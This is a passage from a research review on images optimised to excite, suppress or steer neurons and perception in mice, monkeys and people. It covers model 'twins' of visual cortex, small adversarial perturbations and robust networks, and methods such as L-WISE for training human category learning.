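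A twin's outputs can be more reliable than its internal settings. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that the neurons' preferred screen positions, as read from the twin's settings, were closer to the centre of the monitor than those from a classical measurement. The cause could be a bias in the twin or the simplifying assumptions of the classical method. When the researchers applied the classical method to the twin's predicted responses, the positions closely matched those from the living animal.

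The method has also spread beyond the cortex. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026) uses a predictive model of the nerve endings that carry signals from the eye to the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain. The stimuli that most excite these endings are short moving patterns instead of still images, and many suggest that the endings respond best to complex motion. Other groups have used fMRI to model whole regions of the human brain at a much coarser scale.

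### Features that suppress a neuron

In most of this work, researchers looked for the images that excite a neuron most. Images can also suppress a neuron that fires steadily when the animal sees a grey screen, though they can hardly lower the firing of one that is already almost silent. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, looked for both exciting and suppressing images and found that many neurons in V1 and V4 have one feature that excites them and another that suppresses them.

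They recorded from 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons in macaques and fitted a twin for each area. The V1 twin predicted responses well enough to use for 98% of its neurons, but the V4 twin did so for only 52%. They then used gradient ascent and descent to search for the images that would excite each neuron most and least, and ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response. They concentrated on neurons that responded in a graded way to many pictures. These neurons tended to have a higher baseline firing rate.

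For these neurons, the photographs with the lowest predicted responses resembled one another about as much as those with the highest did. This suggests that particular features suppressed the neurons, because photographs that only lacked the preferred feature should have been a random mixture. A V4 neuron might be excited by one type of contour and suppressed by another type, a different texture or a different combination of colours. In V1, the suppressing pattern could differ from the preferred one in angle, fineness or texture. Simulations of textbook simple and complex cells did not reproduce these findings. The simple cells responded least to their preferred stripes shifted sideways, and the images that produced the lowest responses in complex cells had nothing obvious in common.

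Karantzas and colleagues report the same general pattern in three visual areas of the mouse, although the features differed. They also cite independent recordings from V4 in which neurons had both preferred and "anti-preferred" images.

Similarity to the two features explains only part of a neuron's behaviour. For the graded V4 neurons, it accounted for 23% of the variation in predicted responses to photographs, compared with 4% when the team used random images in place of the two extremes. Neurons in the same area also seem to share features, so an image that strongly excites one neuron is likely to strongly excite or suppress others. That may be one reason it is difficult to raise activity at a single V4 site without affecting its neighbours.

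The measured evidence for suppression comes from ordinary photographs. The monkeys saw 75 test pictures during the V1 recordings and 150 during the V4 recordings, none of them used to fit the twins. For the graded neurons, the test picture with the lowest predicted response generally pushed firing below baseline. For neurons that respond to only a few pictures, the twin's predictions were no better than chance at identifying a suppressing image.

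The team did not show the optimised suppressing images to the animals. They tested the images on separately trained networks, which also predicted very low responses, but those networks were trained on the same recordings and could share some of the same errors. The drop below baseline that an optimised image can cause in these neurons is therefore still a prediction, whereas Walker and colleagues directly measured the effect of their most exciting images.

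## Small changes to photographs that shift neural activity in monkeys (2020 to 2025)

Since 2020, several groups have made limited changes to ordinary photographs, aiming to change neurons' firing substantially while keeping what the picture shows much the same. The 2019 experiments had set no tight limit on how far an optimised picture could depart from a photograph, and many of the resulting pictures showed nothing recognisable.

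### Faces altered to mislead face-selective neurons

IT contains patches where most neurons respond far more to faces than to other objects. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, fitted an encoding model to 22 neurons in such a patch, using one monkey's responses to about 1,000 pictures. They then altered photographs of human faces so that the neurons would respond as they do to monkey faces. The most effective version of the search minimised

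$$\|\hat r(x+\delta)-p\|^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the list of 22 predicted responses and $p$ the neurons' average measured response to real monkey faces. An extra penalty discouraged fine-grained noise.

The team compared this with methods that used no model of neurons. One blended the photograph with the most similar monkey face out of 250, sometimes after shifting or rotating that face to fit. Another used CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn one kind of picture into another. A third followed the 2018 method of Elsayed and colleagues and optimised the photograph against 14 object-recognition networks.

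The two monkeys only looked at a dot while the pictures appeared, so the team used their neurons' responses to judge whether a picture had "misled" them. The team trained a classifier to tell human from monkey faces using only these responses, and it was correct about 98% of the time. An altered human face counted as a success if the classifier labelled the neurons' response to it as a response to a monkey face. By contrast, human participants saw each picture for at least a second, with no masking pattern afterwards, and pressed a key to say what it was.

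| Change attempted | Best result in monkey neurons | Best result in people |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% (CycleGAN) | 64% (neuron model) |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% (aligned blend) | 77% (aligned blend) |
| Random noise to human face | 91% (aligned blend) | 94% (plain blend) |

These are the success rates at the largest change the team allowed. The neuron model was useful only in the first row, the hardest of the three, where it misled people 64% of the time, compared with 14% for the most effective kind of untargeted damage to the picture. With the monkeys' own neurons it reached just 19%, so the model worked better on people than on the species it was based on. CycleGAN's 21% is less impressive than it looks, because the same change turned upside down scored 16%.

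The neural result in the second row is hard to interpret because blurring a monkey face or adding noise to it also pushed the classifier towards "human", and the team could not explain why. People mistook these altered faces for human ones much less often.

The changes were large by the standards of research on adversarial images. The typical change to a pixel value was 14 to 28 out of 255, which for a colour picture means a total length of about 21 to 43. Changes at the upper end were roughly large enough to blend a human face halfway into the nearest monkey face, although blending alone made the neuron classifier err only about 10% of the time.

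Pictures optimised against the 14 networks had almost no effect on the neurons and little on people. This need not contradict the 2018 result, a difference of a few percentage points, because Yuan and colleagues collected only 80 to 100 human judgements for each method at each size of change, too few to detect an effect that small. The networks were much easier to mislead than people. In the human-to-monkey direction, fooling people half the time took a change about 19 times as large as the one that made the 14 networks' combined verdict wrong on half the pictures. Part of that gap arises because a computer can follow a network's gradient directly.

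### IT sites respond to changes people can hardly see

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, used far smaller budgets, with total lengths from 1 to 10. A change of length 1 is too small to turn a single black pixel white. Spread evenly over a colour picture of standard size, it shifts each colour value by about two-thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

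They recorded from 21 IT sites in a monkey and defined each site's sensitivity as

$$\tilde s(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\bigl|r(x)-r(x+\delta)\bigr|\Bigr]$$

The part in brackets is the largest change in the response to photograph $x$ that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The team averaged this over photographs and divided by $\sigma$, which is how much the site's response normally varies from one photograph to another. Dividing by $\sigma$ allows comparison between a site, whose response is measured in spikes per second, and a unit in a network, whose output has no natural scale.

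A computer can get close to the maximum for a network unit by following its gradient, but that gradient isn't available for a site in a living brain, so the team ran a closed loop over six days. They began with a robust ResNet-50, connected at random to the 21 sites, and used it to compute a perturbation for each site. They showed the monkey the original and altered photographs, retrained the whole model on the responses, and repeated the process the next day with new photographs. By the sixth day, changes of length 1 had 2.7 times the measured effect of those on the second day.

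Noise could easily have inflated these figures, because the absolute difference between two noisy recordings is above zero even when nothing has changed. The team therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the model had predicted and negative if it went the other way. Pure noise then averages to zero, and any wrong prediction lowers the estimate.

Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 moved by more than ten times their usual variation. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as those units, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. Only the comparison with the ordinary network fits the common belief that primate vision is much sturdier than a neural network. The figure for IT is a lower bound, since an imperfect model will have missed the most effective changes. A better search could only widen the gap between the IT sites and the robust networks.

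Perturbations could also override a site's preference for one category over another. For each of 17 sites, the team took photographs from the ImageNet category to which the site responded least. On average, a change of length 4 raised the response to the level of the site's preferred category. At length 10, the sites fired at an average of 310 spikes per second, against 216 for the preferred category. Guo and colleagues call the resulting pictures superstimuli, but the term overstates what they showed, because they compared the pictures with the average for a category and not with the best photograph they could find. The altered pictures usually did not look like the preferred category.

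In a separate test, 50 people saw two pictures for a tenth of a second each and said whether they were identical. With a change of length 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They got 97% right when the two pictures showed different things, so they were paying attention.

Recognition seems stable even though the neurons behind it react to changes that people can hardly detect. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less stable than people had thought, or that the brain corrects the errors by combining the activity of many neurons. If the brain does combine them, a perturbation tailored to one site need not stop an animal from recognising a dog, which is a reason for caution about the comparison with networks. Nobody has shown that monkeys misidentify pictures as easily as robust networks do.

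Small, optimised changes to photographs can also excite or suppress V4 neurons. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023 preprint; final version in *Nature*, 2026), Cowley, Stan and colleagues altered photographs by an average of 4% of the full pixel range, or about 10 out of 255. Compared with the original photographs, changes designed to excite a neuron raised its measured response by 84% on average, and those designed to suppress it lowered the response by 33%.

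### Steering several sites at once

Altering a picture to shift activity at one neural site usually reveals little about the effect on neighbouring sites. In 2025, Gaziv and colleagues tried to shift the activity of a whole group of IT sites in a chosen direction. They ran six two-day experiments in three monkeys. They built an encoding model from the first day's recordings and used it overnight to compute altered versions of other photographs. On the second day, the monkey saw the originals and altered versions in random order, typically 40 times each.

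The team treated the firing rates at ten sites as a single point in a ten-dimensional space. They rescaled this space so that one unit is the standard deviation of the responses to natural photographs, and removed the correlations between sites. Four units then cover about 95% of the ordinary range in any direction. Raising the firing rate at one site alone moves the point in one direction, and raising the rates at three sites together moves it in another.

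The search minimised an objective with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\Bigl(1-\frac{\Delta\cdot u}{1000}\Bigr)^{2}+10^{6}\,\Bigl[\frac{\|\Delta_{\perp}\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}-b\Bigr]_{+}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the predicted change in the activity of the $n$ sites, $u$ is the target direction, $\Delta_{\perp}$ is the part of the change perpendicular to $u$, and $b$ is a budget for these side effects. The brackets with a plus sign equal zero when their contents are negative.

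The first term shrinks as the activity moves along the target direction. It would reach zero only at a shift of 1,000 units, which no picture could produce, so a larger shift always lowers it. The second term is zero while predicted side effects stay within a fixed limit, and a million times the excess once they go over it. Since the first term can fall by at most 1, even a tiny excess adds more to the total than a larger shift could remove. In practice, the program finds the largest intended shift that keeps predicted side effects within the limit, which the team set between 0.1 and 0.5 units.

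One experiment targeted single sites. Four others targeted combinations of up to five sites, and a group of ten sites has 637 such combinations. In three of those four, the team tested the eight combinations that the model predicted would be easiest to shift and the two it predicted would be hardest, so the average effect is probably larger than it would be across all combinations. In the fourth, they drew ten combinations from the whole pool. The team mostly tried to raise activity because the model predicted smaller effects from trying to lower it.

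### How far the activity moved

At one site, firing rates ranged from 54 to 294 spikes per second on the original photographs. The perturbed photographs produced an average of 514, about 1.75 times the highest rate for an original.

This was a favourable case. Even measured from the top of the site's range on the original photographs, the increase from 294 to 514 spikes per second was 220, nearly as much as the entire range of 240. By the team's rule of thumb, that is close to four units. The typical measured shift along the target direction was 2.7 units, or about two-thirds of the ordinary range.

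The perturbations also shifted activity in unintended directions. For a single photograph, the intended shift was on average 2.6 times the unintended one, but the measure of unintended shift is an average over all the other directions (hence the division by $\sqrt{n-1}$). With ten sites, there are nine other directions. An intended shift of 2.7 units and a ratio of 2.6 imply an unintended shift of about one unit in each of them, and nine such shifts at right angles add up to a total length of about 3.1. The perturbations therefore favoured the chosen direction strongly over any other single direction, but the combined side effects were slightly larger than the intended effect.

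The ratio improved to 4.9 when the team averaged the responses over several photographs, because the side effects differed between photographs and partly cancelled, while the intended shift stayed the same. With ten sites, the side effects would then total about 60% of the intended shift. An animal would benefit from this averaging only if the areas that receive signals from IT add them up over one or two seconds, and the experiments did not examine those areas.

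### A test with simulated eye movements

Outside the laboratory, the eyes jump to a new place several times a second, and IT receives a different view each time. To imitate this, the team took large photographs with a phone and cut eight pieces from each, roughly where a viewer's gaze might land. The monkey saw the pieces in a fixed order for 180 milliseconds each, with a 20-millisecond gap between them. Each piece had its own perturbation, and all eight pushed the activity in the same direction.

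The target was the letters "MIT", drawn on a coarse grid with 11 columns. Each column specified a pattern of activity across six sites, and the team made a separate series of pictures for each column. When the team set the 11 measured patterns side by side, the letters were clearly recognisable. The typical shift was 2.9 units, compared with 3.2 in the usual laboratory presentation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

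The monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed dot while the pictures moved, and the team computed every perturbation in advance. The team proposes augmented-reality glasses as one way to deliver such changes, but the glasses would have to compute each one before the wearer's eyes moved on.

### The gap between the model and the monkey

Some of the imprecision was already present in the model's predictions, before any monkey saw a picture. When the team allowed no side effects, the search found no perturbation that worked, and the best possible ratio the model predicted for the recorded sites was less than 10 to 1. Sites whose activity tends to rise and fall together are hard to change separately with any picture.

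The measured ratios were lower again. The budget capped predicted side effects at 0.5 units, but the measured figures imply about one. Imperfect fitting explains at least part of the gap, because the team's simulated monkey showed a five-fold shortfall even with a training set as large as ImageNet.

It seems surprising that so many photographs could leave such a large error. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation that the simplest kind of regression can illustrate. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, feature $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ across the photographs, the recording noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $N$ photographs. The uncertainty in the fitted weight for that feature is

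$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_i)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N\lambda_i}$$

If one feature has a hundredth of another's variance, the typical error in its weight is ten times as large. This hardly matters for predicting responses to photographs, because each feature adds the same small amount, $\sigma^2/N$, to the expected error. But an optimiser uses the weights to decide how to change an image, so it makes the largest changes to the features whose weights are most inflated. The features that vary least in natural photographs tend to be fine-grained patterns, and Wang and colleagues report that models which fail to control neurons tend to produce such patterns. Penalties on large weights, which Gaziv and colleagues used, reduce the problem but don't remove it.

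Training on more photographs would fix this only slowly, because photographs contain so little of these patterns. Showing the animal the perturbed pictures and retraining the model on the results should work better, and Guo and colleagues did this over their six days. Gaziv and colleagues fitted each model only once, to ordinary photographs. Nobody seems to have combined several days of retraining with a target that involves many sites.

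The choice of network also matters. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared encoding models built on an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one. Both models predicted responses to photographs about equally well. The team then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, with predicted responses ranging from well below normal to well above it, and showed the altered images to the monkey the next day.

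| Correlation between intended and measured response | Robust network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey, five sites | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Second monkey, five sites | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The team also made pictures for which one model predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. Ten sites is a small sample, but Wang (2025), a conference abstract in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes the same pattern with ten networks and five macaques, in areas V3 and V4 as well as IT. The robust networks produced changes in shape, while most of the others produced changes in texture. Ren and Bashivan likewise found that robustness to adversarial changes was the only measure of network performance they examined that predicted how well a network would match V4 responses to naturalistic pictures.

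Models of the human brain have the same weakness. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) perturbed pictures against encoding models fitted to fMRI responses in areas selective for faces, bodies and places. Perturbations with a total length of 5, which people in a small pilot study could not detect, greatly changed the predictions of ordinary models but changed those of robust models much less. McNeal and Ratan Murty treat the large changes as a fault because an invisible change should not alter the brain's response, but the IT recordings show that some invisible changes do alter neurons' firing. The results still suggest a fault, because a perturbation made on one ordinary model often failed to affect another, and when two models disagree about a picture, at least one must be wrong about the brain. The study did not scan anyone looking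 at the altered pictures.

Even good models can overestimate the advantage of synthetic images. Cowley and colleagues searched 500,000 photographs for the one that would drive each V4 neuron most strongly, and also synthesised an image for the same purpose. Their models predicted clearly stronger responses to the synthetic images, but the monkeys' neurons responded about equally to both kinds.

Even with a perfect fit, two further limits would remain. No single pattern works on every photograph, so each view needs its own computation. Standard photo-editing effects also can't replace the computed patterns. When Gaziv and colleagues ran seven Photoshop effects through the model, it predicted weaker intended changes and mostly larger side effects.

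The other is the size of IT, which has some ten million neurons. Each experiment recorded from about ten sites, and the objective penalised changes only at those sites. A perturbation could change the activity of millions of other neurons without increasing the measured side effects. IT activity probably varies along at least 1,000 independent directions, so a ratio measured over ten sites is weak evidence of precision across the whole area.

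### What the monkeys may have seen

Gaziv and colleagues call their changes nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye and ran no detection test like the one in 2022. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the dot, so it is unknown whether the altered photographs looked different to them or would have changed their choices. The team suggests that many different states of IT may accompany the same visual experience, which would explain how a strong shift in activity could pass unnoticed. It is also possible that the animals noticed a difference but had no way to report it.

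Monkeys can report changes in IT activity that experimenters produce directly. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (2024), Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues trained macaques to detect and report pulses of light delivered to IT cortex. Evidence that a model can steer such effects is weaker. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes two experiments that used a model to choose where to stimulate IT electrically in two monkeys. In the first, the model's predictions correlated with the monkeys' choices, but stimulation had no statistically significant overall effect on those choices. In the second, stimulation shifted the choices, but the shifts did not clearly correlate with the model's predictions. The deteriorating signal from the implants prevented further tests.

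Neither experiment used altered photographs to change the activity. Researchers can ask people what they see, and Gaziv and two colleagues had already reported in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023) that small image changes computed on robust networks can strongly alter the category people report.

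## Robust networks and large changes in what people report seeing (2023 to 2026)

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, a 2023 preprint by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, describes an experiment with altered photographs of nine kinds of animal (dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects). People online were asked which animal they saw. Earlier adversarial patterns had shifted people's choices by a few percentage points. With the strongest new patterns, about nine in ten answers did not name the original animal.

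### Pushing people away from one animal and towards another

The team computed the changes with four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially, with perturbations of total length up to 1, 3 and 10 respectively. For each photograph, the team made one perturbation that pushed the network away from the correct animal towards no particular alternative, and eight that each pushed it towards a different one of the other animals.

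They recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no noise pattern afterwards to mask it. The person then chose one of nine labelled buttons, with no time limit. Some trials showed a plain circle or triangle, and mistakes on these gave an estimate of $\gamma$, the share of trials on which a person answered at random. The team used it to correct each measured rate $\hat p$:

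$$p=\frac{\hat p-\gamma/9}{1-\gamma}$$

The average $\gamma$ was 4.9%, which would raise a measured 58% to about 60%, so the correction matters little.

At a total length of 30, perturbations from the network trained at length 3 shifted about 90% of people's answers away from the original animal, while those from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Random noise of the same length also had little effect, with an error rate of 13.4% compared with 11.6% on clean photographs.

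Someone guessing at random among the nine options would miss the original animal 89% of the time, so the 90% figure does not show that people saw a different animal. The perturbations with a chosen target are more informative, because about 60% of answers named the animal the team had picked in advance, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending the photograph with pictures of the target animal, within the same limit on the total size of the change, had no such effect.

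The method also worked on pictures unlike those used to train the network. The success rate was 55% for everyday pictures from phones, the internet and social media, and 70% when the search started from coloured static. The team also pushed pictures towards animals outside the original nine, such as koalas and octopuses, though the effect was weaker on average. They did this by averaging the network's features over 60 photographs of the new animal and moving the picture's features towards that average.

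In a separate test with perturbations of length 20, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo varied how long people saw each picture. The effect differed little between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Exposures as short as 17 milliseconds increased it modestly or not at all.

People were still harder to mislead than networks. The search followed one network's gradient, which nobody can do with a human brain, so comparing people with that network would be unfair. The team instead compared them with a second network of the same design and training but a different random start. People typically needed about twice the perturbation to show the same amount of disruption.

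### Why robust training makes the changes meaningful

The gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise when displayed as a picture. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that the gradient of a robust network follows features that people notice, such as edges, and that moving a picture far enough along it produces an image of another class. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found the same effect in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of a picture. Adversarial training is therefore not the only way to produce the effect.

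Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible images. From any photograph, a few directions of change lead to other natural-looking images, such as a dog with longer ears, while most lead to images that no camera would produce. The gradient $g$ can be split into a natural part and an unnatural part, $g_{\text{off}}$. Adding faint random noise $u$ to the picture changes the network's output by about $g\cdot u$. If $u_{\text{off}}$ is the unnatural part of the noise, then

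$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g\cdot u_{\text{off}})^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g\cdot u)^2\bigr]}=\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

The left side is the share of the network's response to noise that comes from unnatural changes. The right side is the share of the gradient that points along such changes. These shares are equal, so a network that barely responds to unnatural changes must have a gradient that points almost entirely along natural ones.

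Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction alike, but the network must also label its training photographs correctly. It therefore has to stay sensitive to the differences between a dog and a frog, and can stop reacting to other changes with little loss of accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues argue that an ideal classifier's gradient would highlight only the parts of a picture that carry information about its category, such as the animal but not the lawn behind it. It is still a hypothesis that people find gradients meaningful for this reason. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on the same explanation when it uses robust networks to find natural-looking paths between images.

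Too much robustness can also do harm, because a network that responds to almost no differences between images will also fail to respond to useful ones. This may be why training at length 3 worked best in the 2023 experiment, though the three lengths tested are too few to locate the best one. Perturbations from the network trained at length 1 affected people less, and those from the network trained at length 10 disrupted people's answers less for a given budget.

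Robust training is only a partial solution. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the variety of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They repeatedly started from random static and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in the class exceeded 90%, then measured the effective number of independent directions in which the images varied. The images were 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so the maximum was 3,072.

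Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 directions. The images that an ordinary network assigned to one class varied in about 3,060, so its "cat" images fill nearly the whole space of possible pictures. Any photograph is therefore very close to one of these "cat" images, and the program can change the photograph into that image without drawing anything cat-like. For the most robust networks, the number of directions was about 250. Their images usually still looked like noise, but Salvatore and colleagues could recognise a horse, a dog or a deer in a few classes with especially low numbers. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had likewise noticed that searches starting from static often failed to produce a convincing picture of some animals, despite the high average success rate.

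### Did the image change, or the observer?

Bartoldson and colleagues read the 2023 results as a sign that attacks on robust networks can leave a picture with no clear object or with an object of another class. On this reading, a person who answers "frog" is correct if the picture now shows a frog.

The team also tested 2,629 small pictures that misled their best network. Three team members labelled the pictures, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. With GPT-4 as a fourth rater, they judged that 727 of the pictures no longer showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Three raters from one research team are few, but the changes to the pictures were limited to 8 out of 255, only 3.1% of the greatest possible distance between two pictures of that size. The 2023 search could change pictures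 more, because its limit was a total length of 30, which is 7.7% of the greatest distance at the standard size.

Two photographs typically lie about 130 apart, so a change limited to a length of 30 could blend one only 23% of the way into the other. Adding an animal can take a smaller change than a full blend, because the distance of 130 includes differences in background, lighting and position, which can stay the same when an animal is added.

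Suppose a program replaced a single patch with the same patch from another photograph, and the two differed there as much as photographs usually do. A patch covering a share $f$ of the picture would have a length of $130\sqrt{f}$. The budget would then allow

$$f=\left(\frac{30}{130}\right)^2\approx 0.053$$

or a square about 52 pixels on a side. People can recognise animals in pictures only 32 pixels on a side, so this is enough room for a small but complete animal. Spread evenly, the same budget would change every value by about 20 out of 255, enough for visible outlines and fur. The typical distance between photographs therefore can't rule out a new animal.

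Earlier experiments on people set similar limits on the total change to an image, at least for a picture of the standard 224 by 224 pixels. Elsayed and colleagues allowed a larger change, and Veerabadran and colleagues a somewhat smaller one.

| Guide and year | Total length | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten networks together, 2018 | Up to 49 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with a flipped pattern |
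| Six networks, 2023 | Up to 3 to 24 | Choices shifted 3 to 7 points from chance on average |
| One ordinary network, 2023 | 30 | Almost none |
| One robust network, 2023 | 30 | About 60% chose the target animal |

The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. But the last two rows come from the same experiment, with the same limit on how much an image could change, so the size of the change cannot explain the difference between them. Within that limit, optimising against the robust network added features that people recognise.

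Several other results suggest that the pictures really had changed. If people were making hasty mistakes, they should have corrected at least some when they had 800 milliseconds instead of 100. Coloured static contains no animal to misidentify, so when 70% of people saw the target animal in altered static, the search must have put some of the animal's features there. Similar perturbations can also remove an animal. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robust network to make photographs easier to recognise. In a photograph of an antelope, this blurred or nearly erased the buffalo standing behind it.

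People had to choose one of nine answers and could not say "both" or "neither", so someone who saw a dog with a frog's skin might have chosen "frog". This evidence therefore does not show that every altered picture contained a complete new animal. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did not ask people to describe the pictures in their own words, which would have helped to distinguish complete new animals from mixtures.

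For perturbations of this size, the most plausible reading is that the image had changed and people mostly reported what they saw in it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people can be made to see a frog in a picture that still plainly shows a dog. The 2023 result is still surprising because the network used to find these changes had learned only from labelled photographs, with no data on human observers. The preprint's title calls the changes "wormholes" because they connect pictures that are close together in pixel values but far apart in meaning, and the objection does not refute that claim.

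People can report seeing different things in the same image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used an image generator to draw handwritten digits near the border between two categories, such as digits that one network classified as a 3 and another as a 7. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, who disagreed about more than half of the images. They then trained a separate model on each person's answers. For 241 of the 246 people, the individual model predicted their choices better than a model of the whole group did.

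Wei and colleagues next used the models of two people to generate digits that the two should read as different numbers. These digits produced the intended disagreement more often than a random baseline did. Both people saw the same picture, so the difference must come from the observers. However, the pictures were ambiguous by design, and the models predicted differences that already existed between the two people.

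### Where robust networks and people part ways

Robust networks often don't divide images into categories as people do, even though they can guide changes that people recognise. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, Reznik and colleagues searched for generated images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed. Each network matched people's choices only about half the time.

The 1,008 pictures covered eight categories, including lions, tailed frogs, race cars and container ships. Ten people judged each picture, with no time limit. On pictures that all ten people put in the same category, the four networks agreed with people 45% to 55% of the time. The match was no better on these pictures, so vagueness does not explain why it was poor.

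The average for the four networks had to be 50% by design, but an individual network could have done much better. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, with realistic variation between people, that network scored 86% to 88%. The real networks did better on pictures designed to make other networks disagree, matching 65% to 72% of people's choices, so the search had evidently found errors specific to the networks it targeted. Among the 17 further networks, those that withstood attacks better did not match people's choices noticeably better.

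Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only near the photographs it learned from. This is probably part of the explanation, but the 2023 perturbations were ten times as large as those used to train the best network and still moved people's answers in the intended direction.

The difference between the two searches may matter more. The 2023 search raised one network's confidence in a target, which it could do by making the picture look more like the target or by exploiting the network's errors. The 2026 search required two networks to disagree, which made it much more likely to select errors. The networks were also trained differently, with those in the 2026 study trained to resist changes of up to 4 out of 255 per value. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had found that networks trained with per-value limits steered pictures less effectively than those trained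 with a limit on the change's total length.

### Helping people learn categories

L-WISE, whose team included Gaziv and DiCarlo, used a robust network to strengthen the correct category instead of replacing it. In the first test, 62 people saw photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. Perturbations of length 20 raised accuracy from 75% to 84%. Three standard methods of improving contrast, lighting or colour had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more on average.

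The network's score for the correct category also helped to predict which unaltered photographs people would get wrong. Talbot and colleagues combined these predictions with altered photographs in a training course for beginners. The course starts with the easiest tenth of the photographs and gradually adds harder ones. Perturbations in the first block have a length of up to 8. This limit halves with each block, and the perturbations stop after the sixth. The last two blocks use unaltered, randomly chosen photographs.

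The team tried the course on three tasks: telling apart four species of moth, telling apart four kinds of skin lesion, and telling benign colon tissue from precancerous tissue. Learners received feedback after each of 128 training pictures, then took a test of 40 new pictures without feedback. The objection about redrawn images does not apply to this test, because the test pictures were unaltered and any improvement has to come from what the learners had learned.

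Beginners who took the course did better on all three tests and finished training 20% to 23% sooner than those who trained on random, unaltered pictures. The paper reports accuracy gains of 33% to 72%, measured as increases in the margin above guessing. For moths, accuracy was 60% with the course and 47% without it. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin was 35 points instead of 22, an increase of just under 60%.

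To find out which part of the course helped, the team also tested each part alone, with the pictures in the planned order or shuffled.

| Training pictures | Moths: test accuracy | Moths: training time (minutes) | Skin lesions: test accuracy | Skin lesions: training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unaltered | 47% | 14.0 | 38% | 13.5 |
| Altered, with changes fading out | 58% | 11.8 | 45% | 13.1 |
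| Altered, shuffled | 53% | 15.1 | 39% | 13.3 |
| Unaltered, easiest first | 49% | 13.9 | 44% | 11.5 |
| Unaltered, easier on average, shuffled | 58% | 12.6 | 45% | 11.0 |
| Full course | 60% | 11.1 | 47% | 10.5 |

Altering the pictures helped, provided that the changes faded out over the course. But learners who saw easier, unaltered photographs in shuffled order did about as well on the test, and combining the two methods in the full course did not make learners significantly more accurate than either method alone. The clearest extra benefit of the full course was that it shortened training by a further 5% to 6%. Course designers may do better to use the network only to choose photographs, since this gives most of the benefit without showing learners altered images.

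Strong perturbations to the photographs of skin tended to turn benign moles into similar smooth, uniform blobs, which makes the contrast with melanoma clearer but hides how varied real moles are. The photographs came mostly from people with pale skin. A network trained on them might make every melanoma look more like a melanoma on pale skin, and learners could then be worse at recognising the disease in patients with darker skin. Choosing only the easiest photographs could introduce the same bias. The learners were online volunteers who took the test in the same session as the training, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit lasts or would extend to medical students.

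## Images made to activate chosen regions of the human brain (2023 to 2026)

The experiments with robust networks recorded what people said they saw but did not measure their brain activity. Since 2023, several groups have optimised images to activate particular regions of the human brain. In mice and monkeys, optimised images had already activated many single neurons more strongly than photographs did. The evidence for whole regions in people is weaker, partly because most of these groups never showed their images to anyone in a scanner.

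### Six volunteers and three target regions

In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) scanned people and targeted three regions: the fusiform face area, the extrastriate body area and the visual word form area, which respond most to faces, bodies and written words respectively.

The team fitted its encoding models to the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. For each person, the team used ridge regression on AlexNet features to predict the average response of each region. It then averaged the eight people's models into one group model.

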